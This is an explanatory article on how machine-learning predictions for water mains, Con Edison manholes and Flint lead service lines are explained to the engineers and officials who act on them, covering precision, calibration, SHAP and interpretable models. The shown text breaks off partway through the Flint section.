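# Explaining machine-learning predictions to the engineers and officials who run public infrastructure

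## What officials are shown, and what counts as an explanation

Cities and utilities use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases, to decide which pipe to dig up, which manhole to inspect and when to warn the public. The engineers and officials who act on the predictions usually have no training in machine learning. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable, call them non-expert decision makers, although they are experts in the infrastructure. An explanation is anything that accompanies a prediction to convey why the model made it or how far to trust it. It may be a chart, a map, a paragraph of text or, if the model is simple enough, the model itself.

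Explanations matter because public agencies seldom let the software act alone. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) treats the model and the official who acts on it as a single decision-making system. A person must decide before the output leads to action, an arrangement called having a human in the loop, so a good prediction helps only if that person uses it well.

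The Suffolk County Water Authority in New York has 6,100 miles of water mains and about 500 breaks a year, each costing $6,000 to $10,000 to repair. According to WSHU public radio's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026), the authority now plans replacements with software that scores mains on Likelihood of Failure and Consequence of Failure. Staff can raise the priority of a main that runs past a hospital or a dialysis centre.

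### From a probability to a list of pipes

In a smaller example with invented numbers, a water engineer looks after 1,000 pipes and has money to replace ten this year. If she does nothing, 20 will break. A model computes each pipe's probability of breaking, such as 11% for a pipe under Mill Street. She may see those probabilities, only a ranking of the pipes by probability, or only an alarm for each pipe whose probability exceeds a threshold.

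Raleigh Water's *Machine Learning Projects*, a page on the North Carolina utility's website, describes models used for ranking and for alarms. One model predicts which water mains are most likely to break, so that the utility can replace them before they fail. Another processes readings from 51 flow meters and five level monitors in the sewers and alerts staff to early signs of a blockage. A ranking suits a yearly budget because the money available determines how many pipes can be replaced. When a problem could happen that night, an alarm is more suitable, but someone has to choose the threshold that triggers it.

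Engineers often see a score instead of a probability. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems*, rates the likelihood of failure from 0 to 5. Unless someone has checked such a scale against real breaks, an engineer can't assume that a 4 means an 80% chance of failure, or twice the chance of a 2. The dissertation's review of current renewal methods found that real-world validation was limited and often internal.

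Two numbers describe how good a list is. Precision is the share of the model's flags that turn out to be real events, and recall is the share of real events that the model flags. If six of the engineer's top ten pipes would have broken, precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/20. (Where crews dig to find out what a pipe is made of, the share of excavations that find a pipe needing replacement is the hit rate, which is precision measured with a shovel.) Flagging more pipes catches more breaks and wastes more effort:

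| What the engineer acts on | Pipes flagged | Flagged pipes that break | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-ranked pipes | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30% |
| An alarm above 5% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 60% |
| An alarm above 3% | 150 | 16 | 11% | 80% |

The same 11% prediction for the Mill Street pipe sets off an alarm at either threshold but does not put the pipe on the list of ten.

Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk*, built a model to predict water main breaks in Syracuse, New York, which can replace the mains under 52 of its 5,263 blocks every three years. City staff received a table listing street, block, road surface rating and risk score (81 for the 900 block of East Hampton Avenue). On historical data, 32 of the 52 top-ranked blocks had a break within three years, a precision of 0.62. Recall was only 0.07, mostly because the city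 can replace so few mains. The figures imply that roughly 450 blocks had breaks, so even a perfect list of 52 would have caught only about 11% of them. An official who sees "recall: 7%" without knowing that maximum could easily reject a useful model.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen, which precision and recall don't measure. If the model gives 100 pipes an 11% chance each of breaking, about 11 should break. If every probability in the engineer's table were halved, the top ten pipes would stay the same, but anyone using the halved figures to budget for repairs would budget for half the breaks. Kumar and colleagues checked calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and comparing the average prediction in each with the observed rate. The two matched well in the low-risk bins. In the top bin, more blocks had breaks than the model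 predicted, but that bin held only six blocks. Calibration is hardest to check for the highest-risk pipes because there are so few of them, yet those are the pipes the engineer spends money on.

### Forms of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly. It might add points for each past break and each decade of age, and the engineer could redo the sum by hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for building such models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main objection, as *Graph Transformer-Based Flood Susceptibility Mapping* (2025) summarises it, is that a separate explanation can never represent the original model perfectly.

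The Syracuse results give her some support. Logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, reached a precision of 0.58, against 0.62 for the winning model, a combination of 100 small decision trees. That is a difference of about two blocks on a list of 52. Ranking blocks by their past breaks reached 0.48. The city of Sugar Land, Texas, tested whether machine learning improved its pipe priorities when the only data were work orders, a basic inventory and consequence ratings. Poudel and Surface (2026), in *Probing Hype Between Pipes*, conclude that traditional risk scores remain reliable with data of that kind, though better data may change the answer. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, point out that readable models need carefully prepared inputs, which are hard to produce when an agency's records come from many sources.

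If the agency does use a complex model, the most common explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. *Evaluating Pavement Deterioration Rates Due to Flooding Events Using Explainable AI* (2025), a study of flood-damaged roads, describes the two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many variants of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original case. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among the inputs. The two methods can divide the credit for the same prediction differently. Both give local explanations, which cover the prediction for one pipe. A chart of which inputs matter across the whole network is a global explanation, and an engineer who confuses the two kinds will misjudge particular pipes.

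A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one so that people can read it instead. It is often a set of rules, such as "if a pipe predates 1930 and has broken twice in five years, it is high risk." The surrogate is trained to predict the complex model's output, not the breaks themselves. When the two models disagree about a pipe, the rules shown to the engineer don't explain the complex model's prediction, which is the one in use.

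Other explanations use examples. The software can show the engineer past pipes that resemble the one under Mill Street and what happened to them. Or it can show a counterfactual, the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) use counterfactuals to explain leak alarms in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*. Their software estimates the pressure at each sensor from readings elsewhere in the network and detects events from the difference between the estimated and measured pressures. The explanation is the change in readings that would have prevented the alarm. Several quite different changes may qualify, and it isn't obvious which an operator should see.

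Many officials get none of this and see only a map. *Utilizing machine learning to prevent water main breaks* (2020) shows the Western Water network in Australia with projected failures over 15 years, in darker red where the probability is higher. Such a map shows where failures are likely but not why, and people tend to supply their own explanations. In Syracuse, some believed that toxic soil near Onondaga Lake made mains there break more often. When Kumar and colleagues mapped the breaks, they instead found small clusters, typically on a single main.

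A display of uncertainty also shows how far off the estimate could be, for instance "11%, plausibly between 4% and 20%". A written summary puts the output into sentences. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a large language model write such summaries to suit each reader. The reason given is that data engineers often hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, while the decision maker wants to know what would happen if she intervened and whether the data are any good.

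### A Shapley calculation

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Here the players are the model's inputs. Suppose the model uses only age and material, and its average prediction over all pipes, called the base value, is 2%. For the Mill Street pipe, the expected prediction is 5% given only its age, 4% given only its material, and 11% given both. The difference between 11% and the base value is nine percentage points, which SHAP divides between age and material.

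The answer depends on which input is revealed first. If age comes first, it raises the prediction from 2% to 5%, a contribution of 3 percentage points, and material then raises it from 5% to 11%, a contribution of 6. If material comes first, it contributes 2 points and age contributes the remaining 7. The Shapley value is each input's average contribution over the two orders, which is 5 points for age, (3 + 7)/2, and 4 for material, (6 + 2)/2. These add up to the full nine-point rise.

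For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that, among explanations that add up contributions, only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input whose effect grows in a revised model must not lose credit.

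That is a strong result about dividing credit, but it is easy to read too much into it. Of the nine points, age alone adds three and material alone adds two. The other four appear only when the two inputs occur together, and the method splits them evenly. A chart with a bar of 5 for age and a bar of 4 for material does not show this split, and the engineer might well conclude that any pipe of that age carries five extra points, whatever its material.

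The Syracuse model had ten inputs, hence 1,024 possible sets, and software usually approximates the sum. One common shortcut assumes that the inputs are independent. But the Syracuse researchers had assumed that every pipe from before 1920 was cast iron and every pipe from after 1960 was ductile iron, so age and material were not independent. The shortcut would therefore include predictions for ductile-iron mains from 1905, which never existed. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, list dependent inputs and interactions between inputs as two of the reasons a correctly computed explanation can lead to a wrong conclusion.

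The attribution also does not show why pipes break. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, illustrates this with simulated software subscribers. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew because heavy users do both, not because bugs encourage renewal. In Syracuse, the best predictor was the number of recent breaks on a block. Kumar and colleagues interpret those breaks as a sign that the main is already corroded, since the usual repair welds iron over the crack and leaves the rest of the pipe as it was.

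The attribution also does not show that the prediction is right. The contributions would still sum to 11% if someone had entered the wrong age. Wrong ages are a concern in old networks. Syracuse's digital map held the age, diameter and material of about 2% of its mains, and the researchers estimated many installation years from property tax records for homes on the block. If a chart for one of these pipes attributes five points to age, that figure may be based on a guessed installation year.

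### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Faithfulness, which some papers call soundness, is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how far it agrees with what the reader already believes. The two often differ. The Syracuse water department had long considered cast iron inferior to ductile iron, and local experts expected material to matter a great deal, but it had little importance in the model. The engineers would therefore have found a chart that ranked material as the most important factor more plausible than a faithful one.

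The engineers may still have been right about pipes. Because the researchers had filled in much of the material column from the installation year, the model could get most of the same information from the year. Kumar and colleagues call material unimportant in their results but list it among the important factors in their conclusion. Ranking blocks by age alone did barely better than chance (0.10 against 0.08), yet age mattered in the model in combination with other inputs. Lundberg and Lee cite as an advantage of SHAP that its attributions agreed better with human intuition in user studies. Such agreement is reasonable to want, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

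People may accept a model's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or reject it when it is right, which is called underreliance. Four of the engineer's ten pipes would not have broken, so replacing those four because they were on the list is overreliance. Strictly, these terms apply only to yes-or-no outputs. If a pipe with a 60% probability of breaking stays intact, that doesn't prove the model wrong, because a probability can only be checked against a group of such pipes. Underreliance is a common complaint about leak detection. Artelt and colleagues report that operators often distrust the algorithms and may prefer their own judgment. They also report that operators who cannot see the reasons for an algorithm's classifications tend to think it misses more than it does. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

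False confidence means trusting a prediction, or one's own understanding of it, more than the evidence supports. A person can have it even when their decision is correct. An engineer may replace the right pipe but be wrongly convinced that its material was the cause, and the error will show only when she assesses the next pipe. Asking her whether she understood will not reveal the error, but it might show up in a simulation test, in which a person predicts the model's output for a new case.

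### Who needs an explanation, and for what

An explanation that serves one official may be useless to another. Amarasinghe and colleagues, drawing on their work in over a hundred public-policy projects, distinguish five uses:

| Use | Who reads the explanation | What it should help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Developers | Find errors, such as an input that contains information from after the event |
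| Trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators, people who act on predictions | Judge whether the model's general way of working is reasonable |
| Whether to intervene | People who act on predictions | Tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones |
| Which intervention to choose | People who act on predictions | Match the response to the factors behind the risk |
| Recourse | Affected individuals | Dispute false data, or change what led to the decision |

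The pipe engineer mostly has to decide whether to intervene. Amarasinghe and colleagues show why this is difficult, using inspections for lead hazards in homes. If 5% of homes have a hazard, a model that is right about 30% of the homes it flags is six times better than random inspection, but still wrong seven times in ten. An explanation is useful to the engineer if it helps her spot the pipes that the model has wrongly flagged. For example, she might see that a pipe's high score depends on two breaks that she knows a contractor caused with a digger, and take that pipe off the list. A list of attributions may not be enough for this, and she may also want to know how the model has done on similar pipes.

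She also has some choice in how to intervene. Syracuse put leak sensors on its riskiest mains and encouraged developers to replace an at-risk main when they were already working on a site. Attributions give her at best hints about which intervention to choose, because they reflect correlations.

A budget official needs to know whether a method produces better choices than the present one, and by how much, rather than the arithmetic of Mill Street. Aurora Water in Colorado had to make the case for its model to its City Council. Xylem, the vendor, reports in *Utility Justifies an Increase in Their Capital Spending Budget* that the model had to be easy for the council to interpret, and that the utility went on to justify raising its three-year budget from $5 million to $28 million. The bigger budget is evidence that the council was persuaded, but not that its members could have said where the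 model was likely to fail. Calibration results and a comparison of the model's precision with the old method's would have helped them more than any chart of influential inputs.

The resident wants recourse, a way to change the decision. Suppose her street has flooded three times and is not on the list. A counterfactual such as "the street would qualify if the main were 20 years older" is accurate but doesn't help her. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore want such explanations to name changes that a person can make. There are few such changes for a water main, but she can check whether the utility recorded all three breaks. Under a scheme like Suffolk County's, she can also ask whether her street ranks low because its main is sound or because there is no hospital on the street. The second reason reflects a choice of priorities, which she can take up with elected officials.

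When Amarasinghe and colleagues reviewed the existing methods against these five uses, they found that no well-designed user study had thoroughly validated the usefulness of any of them. They ask for trials in which the officials who will do the work use real data on real problems, both with and without explanations, and they want researchers to measure results before opinions. For the pipe engineer, that means counting how many pipes break among the ten she picks from the predictions alone and among the ten she picks after reading the explanations. She would have to use old records, because once she replaces a pipe, she can't find out whether it would have broken.

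## Manhole risk rankings in New York

Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) is an investor-owned utility that supplies electricity to New York City. In 2004 it began working with researchers at Columbia University to find out whether its old records could predict failures. One result was a ranking of manholes by risk of fire, explosion or smoke. Con Edison tested the ranking against events it had withheld from the researchers, and the researchers built tools to show its engineers why a manhole ranked where it did.

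The danger comes from the low-voltage cables that run under every street. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) explains that a cable's insulation can break down over several years and then ignite. Smoke may rise from a manhole, fire may spread through the ducts to the next one, and gases trapped under a solid cover may explode. Manhattan has 21,216 miles of underground cable, far too much to replace every few years or fit with sensors throughout, so the company needed to know where to look first. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues) reports that many of the company's engineers doubted that anyone could predict manhole events.

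### From old records to a ranked list

Some of the records dated from the 1880s, and none were designed for prediction. Con Edison's accounting department held the cable records, while the manhole locations came from a different source, so the researchers first had to work out which cables entered which manholes. They tried matching the two tables on each manhole's type, number and a code for its three-block area, but this worked for only about half of the cable records.

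They then standardised the spelling and tried neighbouring area codes, because staff often entered the wrong code for a manhole on a boundary. Main cables are limited in length, so when the researchers knew one end of a cable and had several candidates for the other, they chose the nearest. This raised the match rate to about three-quarters. About 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, which pointed to further errors. The final table for Manhattan had more than 220,000 cable records and 53,000 manholes. Because of this matching, some of its entries are informed guesses, like the installation years in Syracuse.

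The history of events came from more than 150,000 trouble tickets, the notes that dispatchers type while they direct a repair. The notes are full of shorthand and misspelled street names, and "service box", a type of manhole, appears in at least 38 spellings. Software corrected each address, found it on a map and compared its location with that of the manhole whose number was in the ticket. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, the researchers discarded the location.

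The researchers also had to decide which events were serious. At first they relied on each ticket's trouble code, such as the one for a manhole fire. Con Edison engineers then labelled a sample of tickets by hand, and their labels did not match the codes. The researchers stopped using the codes to measure seriousness and trained a second model on the engineers' labels. It uses a ticket's words, length and other details to classify it as a serious event, a possible warning sign or irrelevant.

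Steve Ierome, the most experienced engineer on the project, had a theory that minor events at a manhole foreshadow serious ones. The Columbia researchers could not read the tickets at first and did not trust them, but he turned out to be right. Past events became one of the most important inputs, together with the number and age of the cables. The engineers' intuition was less helpful on timing. They thought that predictions about 60 days ahead would be useful, but the data could not support forecasts that precise, and the researchers settled on a year. (A later model with better data made reasonably accurate short-term predictions.)

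The ranking model is a weighted sum. Its inputs include the number of serious events that began in the manhole, the number of main cables, the number of service cables from the 1930s, and whether the cover has vents. To rank manholes for 2010, the researchers fitted the weights by using records from before 2009 to predict the events of 2009. They then applied the same weights to records from before 2010. In symbols, manhole *x* gets the score

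$$f(x)=\sum_j \lambda_j x_j$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is an input and *λ<sub>j</sub>* its weight. A method called the P-Norm Push chooses the weights that minimise

$$R_p(\lambda)=\sum_{k}\Bigl(\sum_{i}e^{-[f(x_i)-f(x_k)]}\Bigr)^p$$

where *i* runs over the manholes that had a serious event in the training year and *k* over those that did not. A quiet manhole adds a large penalty if it scores above manholes that burned. Suppose that one burned manhole scores 1 and two quiet ones score 3 and 2. With *p* = 1, the quiet manholes add penalties of about 7.4 and 2.7, so the higher one accounts for 73% of the total. With *p* = 4 the penalties are about 2,981 and 55, and its share is 98%. A large *p* therefore makes the method concentrate on mistakes at the top of the list, where crews will go first.

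The method ranks manholes by risk but doesn't estimate probabilities. An engineer can't tell from the scores whether the first manhole is twice as dangerous as the hundredth, and she has no predicted probabilities to check against actual outcomes. Con Edison ran into this limit with its feeders, the high-voltage cables that supply the local network. Managers decide on replacements based on how much reliability they get for the money, so the researchers added estimates of the time between failures. In one example, replacing 34 of the riskiest sections of a Brooklyn feeder for about $650,000 would lengthen the expected time between failures from 140 to 192 days.

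### Report cards and maps

Con Edison wanted the manhole model to be both accurate and intuitive, according to *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009). To meet both goals, the researchers built a tool that gathers the data on any manhole into one document, which the company's staff nicknamed a report card. Before then, a case study of one manhole took several days and was still incomplete.

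Rudin and colleagues print a sample card for a manhole in Chinatown, with the address changed. It is one that they would recommend for early inspection:

| Part of the card | What it contains for this manhole |
|---|---|
| Trouble tickets | 14 tickets from 1996 to 2009: one manhole fire, five smoking manholes and eight partial outages. Ten of the 14 events began in this manhole |
| Inspections | Five visits, in 2005 and 2009, four of which found something to repair |
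| Cables | Eight sets, the oldest from 1931 and the newest from 2004, one with no installation year |

For each ticket, the card also gives the number of lines the dispatchers typed and whether they mentioned certain repairs. An engineer can quickly see that the trouble was getting worse, since four of the five smoking events fell between November 2008 and September 2009. But she could overrate the evidence if she counted the inspections and tickets as separate warnings, because they are partly records of the same incidents. Crews inspected the manhole on the day of one smoking event in March 2009 and on the day after another that September.

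Rudin and colleagues write that the card gives the reasons for a manhole's rank and lets experts roughly estimate its vulnerability at a glance. But the sample card shows the data behind the prediction without any weights or breakdown of the score. The engineer has to draw her own conclusion from the data, and she can agree with the rank without learning much about how the model weighed the same facts. She might worry about the cables from 1931, while the model ranked the manhole near the top because of its recent tickets.

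The second tool was a map built on Google Earth. One view coloured the manholes by predicted vulnerability and showed the main cables between them. Another showed past tickets on the streets, and clicking a ticket opened its full text. Engineers could use the map to see whether trouble clustered on a block and whether the data matched what they knew of the block. Tickets were placed by street address, so a hurried reader could wrongly assume that the nearest manhole was the one involved when it might not be.

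For feeders, the researchers also charted which kinds of input influenced the predictions most in different weather. They added up the model's weights in each category and divided by the total. Disturbances in power quality had the largest share in both hot and snowy weather. This is a global explanation taken directly from the model, not from a surrogate. It can still mislead, because sums of weights are comparable only if the inputs are on similar scales, and a positive weight can cancel a negative one.

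Radeva and colleagues list three uses of the report cards: removing outliers, removing inputs that only seem predictive, and judging the quality of the model. Outliers matter because a component moves up the ranking when the software wrongly links a few extra events to it, and enough such errors can fill the top with false alarms. Someone who reads the cards for the highest-ranked manholes has a good chance of noticing these errors.

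Inputs that only seem predictive can be hard to spot. After a serious event, crews often install more neutral cables, which normally carry no current. The researchers had only a recent snapshot of the cables, so they left out the share of neutral cables because a high share was a sign that a manhole had already had an event. Elsewhere in the project, confusion about time zones made some consequences of a failure appear to come before it, so the models made perfect predictions by detecting failures that had already happened. A good score on past data hides such mistakes, but an engineer who knows the order in which crews do things can recognise them. Most of the changes engineers suggested were to the data and the early processing, not the ranking method.

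### The blind tests

In a blind test, Con Edison kept recent events to itself, received a ranked list from the researchers and checked the list against those events. For the test on the Bronx, the researchers had data through 2007 and part of 2008. Con Edison then looked up which manholes had a fire or explosion in 2009. The counts come from Rudin and colleagues, and precision follows from them:

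| Part of the ranked list | Manholes | Manholes with a serious event | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 44% | 0.29% |
| Top 20% | 5,442 | 10 | 56% | 0.18% |
| Whole list | 27,212 | 18 | 100% | 0.07% |

A random ranking would put about two of the 18 manholes in its top tenth on average, and the chance of it putting eight or more there, as the model did, is roughly one in 6,000. The model's ranking was therefore clearly better than chance. With so few events, though, the share of them that its top tenth would catch over the long run could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The published result also isn't compared with a simpler ranking, such as one by past events alone, which did fairly well for water mains in Syracuse.

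About one in 340 of the flagged manholes burned, but an engineer who hears "44%" may imagine that nearly half would. The list is good for deciding which manholes to visit first, but a year without a fire at a highly ranked manhole is almost no evidence of whether the model was wrong. An engineer could spend a career working on the top tenth and rarely see a prediction come true, so she has little chance to learn from experience how far to trust the model.

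Feeders fail more often than manholes, so their rankings are easier to check. By 2008, more than 60% of feeder failures occurred in the 15% of feeders that the model ranked most at risk, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred in the quarter ranked least at risk.

### Inspections and vented covers

Con Edison began manhole inspections in 2004, and by 2013 crews had visited every manhole at least once. Scheduled inspections take place at least every five years, so a ranking mainly affects which manholes crews visit early and which repairs they do first. Crews must finish urgent repairs before leaving. Other repairs, such as enlarging the manhole, go on a waiting list, which Rudin and colleagues recommend ordering by need.

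To see whether the repairs helped, the researchers compared repaired manholes with similar ones that had not had the same work. Among the 5,000 manholes that the model ranked as most vulnerable, urgent repairs went with a 25% reduction in events. A controlled experiment was impossible because the company had to keep maintaining the grid, so hidden differences between the groups may account for some of the reduction. The researchers also simulated inspection schedules over 20 years. A four-year cycle instead of a six-year one would prevent about 100 events a year and require about 4,000 more inspections. (The paper's text has the two cycles the wrong way round, as its own graphs make clear.)

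The project also informed a programme to replace solid manhole covers with vented ones, which let gases escape. In a filing with the Public Service Commission, the state regulator, Con Edison put the programme's cost at $52.8 million for 2013 to 2017. Rudin and colleagues calculated that venting cut a manhole's yearly probability of a serious event from 1.58% to 0.74%, and that having a vented neighbour reduced it by about 20%. The first result comes from comparing the same manholes before and after venting, so if Con Edison tended to vent manholes that had just had a bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

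The researchers then looked for the smallest set of covers that would leave every manhole either vented or next to a vented one. Their solution reduced the number of covers to install immediately in Manhattan by 15,865. The calculation uses a map of the connections and doesn't require predicting which manhole will burn, so the reduction isn't evidence for the ranking. The company was still installing vented covers in April 2016, according to *Con Edison Secures Safety of Underground System* (2016) in the trade magazine T&D World.

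Two Con Edison engineers later reported in T&D World's *Manhole Safety*, which has figures up to 2018, that the defects found in more than 14 years of inspections were "not highly predictive" of events. One of the engineers, Stanley Lewis, had also co-written the 2014 paper, which found that highly ranked manholes needing major repairs were over one and a half times as vulnerable to serious events as similar manholes that didn't need them. Both findings can be true, because serious events are so rare that they are still very unlikely in the more vulnerable manholes.

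By then the company was replacing types of cable that failed more often than average, especially where aluminium and copper met in the same manhole. It had also installed more than 3,600 monitors that measure heat and gas. When a monitor sends an alarm, an engineer examines the readings and decides whether to send a crew. The article does not mention the ranking model, so it doesn't show whether Con Edison still used it.

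### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, who led the manhole work at Columbia and later moved to MIT, became the best-known advocate of inherently interpretable models, and the New York papers contain an early version of her argument. Rudin and colleagues write that a black box is neither useful nor convincing with data this messy, because the scientists and the engineers must both be able to verify every step. If the engineers understand the inputs, they can find faults and suggest additions, and managers can understand the model well enough to trust it.

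The argument also depends on readable models losing little accuracy. Rudin and colleagues found that cleaning the data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, and they expect any reasonable algorithm to do well once the inputs are good. In a 2019 article, Rudin extended the argument to high-stakes decisions in general. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be as complex as the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. The person who relies on it can't tell whether it is wrong about the case in front of her. If a readable model predicts equally well, she can avoid this problem by using that model instead.

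The main objection to a readable model is that it may predict less well. If a complex model would find more of the manholes that are about to burn, insisting on a readable one would mean more fires. The size of the difference depends on the problem. In Syracuse it was about two blocks on a list of 52, while a rule-based surrogate for Cincinnati's sewer warnings was less accurate than the original model. The New York papers give no figures comparing the two kinds of model on the manhole list, so we can't tell from them what a more complex model would have added. Good inputs are also hard to obtain. Con Edison had a century of records and a university team that included specialists in text processing, and most utilities have neither.

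The New York model may also have been hard to read. The researchers developed hundreds of inputs for it, and few engineers would work through a sum that long. Its definition of a serious event came from the ticket-sorting model, which used roughly 5,000 to 7,000 variables for Manhattan. An engineer could open any ticket and check its label, which is an advantage over a black box, but checking parts of a model doesn't necessarily explain how the whole behaves.

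Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether models that people can read directly are as accurate as complex ones for infrastructure. *Graph Transformer-Based Flood Susceptibility Mapping* cites Rudin's objection, yet its own model is far too complex to read directly. The Sugar Land result supports Rudin's position for the many places that have only basic records. The question has to be answered separately for each system, by building both kinds of model and comparing them on events withheld from training.

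Con Edison's blind tests measured the predictions, but neither of the two papers on the grid reports a test of whether engineers understood the ranking, or whether they chose better manholes with a report card than without one. The three uses that Radeva and colleagues list are all ways of checking the model rather than engineers' understanding of it. The engineers helped correct the data, which is good evidence that they could find faults in the inputs, but it doesn't show that they could predict how the inputs would affect the ranking.

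Con Edison could have used its existing cards to test whether engineers understood the rankings and noticed errors. It could have hidden the ranks, given engineers pairs of cards and asked which manhole the model ranked higher. It could also have added a ticket from another street to some of the cards and counted how many engineers noticed. Researchers have since used apartment prices to test whether a readable model helps people catch errors, but their participants were not engineers deciding which manhole to open.

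## Lead pipe predictions in Flint

Con Edison's engineers worked with the people who built their model, but in Flint, Michigan, a new contractor took over lead pipe replacement halfway through and stopped using a model's predictions for a year. The city dug up thousands of water pipes using the model and thousands without it, which allows a rough comparison.

The pipes are service lines, which connect each building to the water main under the street. In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint to river water to save money. Nobody treated the water properly against corrosion, and lead from the service lines leached into it. In 2016 the city launched the FAST Start programme to replace lines made of lead or galvanised steel, but the city did not know which homes had them.

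### An excavation as the only proof

*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the records available to the city. A property file covered 55,893 parcels of land, with details such as each building's age and value. Pipe materials were recorded on more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement and on a set of hand-marked maps. Some entries read "Copper/?" and others "Copper/Lead". The researchers eventually concluded that the second word usually gave the material of the public half of the line, from the main to a box at the kerb, and the first that of the private half, from the box to the house. A home needs a new line if either half is hazardous.

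The researchers compared the records with pipes that people had since inspected or replaced. About a quarter of the 1,489 homes recorded as "Copper" had lead or galvanised steel in at least one half of the pipe. Of the 84 recorded as "Lead", 24 had copper throughout. Crews had often gone where they expected lead, so these error rates may not hold for the whole city. Still, an official could not safely skip a house just because its record listed copper.

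Testing the tap water was a poor substitute. *Using AI to reduce uncertainty of lead service line replacement* (Schwartz, Abernethy and colleagues, 2020) calculated that relying on the water tests would have led to 2,761 unnecessary excavations and missed 702 homes with lead lines.

The remaining way to find out what a line was made of was to dig. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and about $2,500 for digging up one that turned out to be copper. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, could expose both halves of a line at the kerb for as little as $250, but it could not get through paving, and it failed at 20% to 25% of homes.

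### How the model chose homes

Jacob Abernethy, a computer scientist, and Eric Schwartz, a marketing professor, joined FAST Start with a team of volunteers in the summer of 2016. By then, crews had dug up the lines at only 36 homes. In the next batch, 165 of 171 excavations found lead in the public half. Officials had picked those homes partly because their water tests were bad or young children lived there, so the results were weak evidence about the rest of Flint. Late in 2016 the team estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing, but the final count, ten years later, was about 13,000.

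To get a fairer sample, the researchers asked for hydrovac inspections across the city and had wide freedom to choose the homes. Their system then worked in repeated rounds:

1. A program called XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It gives one probability that the public half of a home's line is hazardous and another for the private half.
2. A statistical layer adjusts these probabilities for location. If crews have dug at only two homes in a voting precinct and found lead at both, the layer pulls the precinct's estimate towards the city average instead of treating every home there as a near certainty.
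3. An inspection rule picks homes for the hydrovac at random, but favours those where the model is unsure. Looking at a pipe that is 99% likely to be lead teaches the model very little.
4. A replacement rule sends the full crews to the homes with the highest probabilities. Whatever they find goes back into the model for the next round.

The inputs included the property file, the old records, water tests and inspections of the private half of the service line from inside basements. A property's age, value and location mattered most. Abernethy and colleagues measured this by counting how often the trees used each input, and they warn against treating these counts as evidence of causes. This is a global explanation, so a resident can't use it to learn why her own home scored 12%.

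The paper's main measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen home with a hazardous line than to a randomly chosen home with a safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model's AUROC is nearly 0.92 in the paper's summary and averages 0.939 in its results section. A form of logistic regression, the readable model that came close to the best model in Syracuse, did markedly worse in Flint.

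On 1,606 homes withheld from training, the model classified 91.6% correctly. It caught 97% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. The paper swaps these two error rates in one place, but only this reading fits its other figures. The homes were chosen at random, so many probably had neighbours in the training data, which makes prediction easier. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) describes keeping whole neighbourhoods out of training to avoid this problem.

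It is less clear how closely the officials followed the model. Abernethy and colleagues write that it had less influence on which homes got new lines, because those decisions were more political and harder to organise. FAST Start found a hazardous line on 81.2% of its replacement visits. In the researchers' simulation, using the model to choose the homes raised that figure to 98.0%, which would have cut the cost of each replaced line by 10.7%. So in 2018 the researchers treated 81% as the officials' own record, which the model could improve on, but by 2020 Webb and colleagues were counting the same period as a success for the model.

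### What officials, crews and residents saw

Officials could get the predictions as a list of addresses, each with a probability of having a hazardous line and a priority of high, medium or low. In a sample list that Schwartz and colleagues show to other cities, one address has a probability of 94.52% and another 2.10%, though no such model is precise enough to justify the decimals. The researchers can also add up the probabilities along a water main to estimate how many hazardous lines it serves, for example 6.8. This estimate is more useful to a contractor who wants to keep a crew on one street.

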